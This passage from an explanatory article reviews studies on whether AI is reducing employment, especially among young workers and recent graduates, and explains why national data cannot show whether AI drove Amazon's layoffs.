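Researchers can use employment data instead of relying on employers' explanations. The Yale Budget Lab tracks the share of workers in each occupation. In an article for Brookings, a think tank, the researchers explained that the share in the most vulnerable occupations should fall if AI were automating jobs at scale. They examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found that the shares were broadly stable. That period ended before Amazon's first round of cuts.

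The lab's update of October 14, 2026, covers a period when AI was more capable and more widely used, and again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Goldman's economists also thought that a wave of AI layoffs had not yet arrived, though they expected larger effects after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

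Studies of young workers have found more of an effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations remained stable. The researchers controlled for events that affected a whole company, so a general correction of overhiring should not explain the result. The result also held when they excluded technology companies. Faisal reported that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put the shortfall at about 19%.

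Amazon's layoffs do not closely match this pattern, because they included senior managers, directors and engineers at several levels, not mainly people at the start of their careers. If AI had affected Amazon as it affected the companies in the payroll data, the clearest sign would probably be fewer junior hires, but Amazon does not report how many junior employees it hires.

Two studies of recent graduates reached different conclusions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers,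 older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

Both can be right, because the Census paper singles out the most exposed majors, whose losses could disappear in an average of all graduates. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, but earns less.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among the young. The reason was that people were taking longer to find new jobs, not that they were losing or leaving jobs faster. Earlier in the year, the Yale lab had found no change in how long people from exposed occupations were unemployed, so researchers do not yet agree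 on this point.

If Kaymak is right, AI may have made it harder for the people Amazon laid off to find new jobs, even if it played no part in their layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring. According to the Stanford research institute SIEPR, human resources executives say their companies merge roles or avoid filling jobs that AI can partly do.

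### Why national data cannot settle Amazon's case

Amazon's cuts are too small to see in national figures. US employers lay off around 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, Axios reported. Even if all 30,000 of Amazon's cuts had been in the United States and taken effect in the same month, they would have been about 2% of that month's layoffs. Economist Ernie Tedeschi told Axios he was "very skeptical of extracting signal from headline layoff notices." It is just as hard to draw conclusions about one employer from the national total.

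Some job losses at Amazon would also not show up in the occupational mix. If AI took over an engineer's work there and another company hired that person as an engineer, the national share of engineers would stay the same.

Most of this research ranks occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them, according to a Brookings article on the limits of the evidence. The research does not record which tools a team used or whether those tools worked. Amazon builds its own AI tools and pushes its staff to use them, so it could have automated more office work than the average employer. It also hired unusually fast during the pandemic, so it could have had more surplus staff. The national averages are consistent with either explanation for the cuts.
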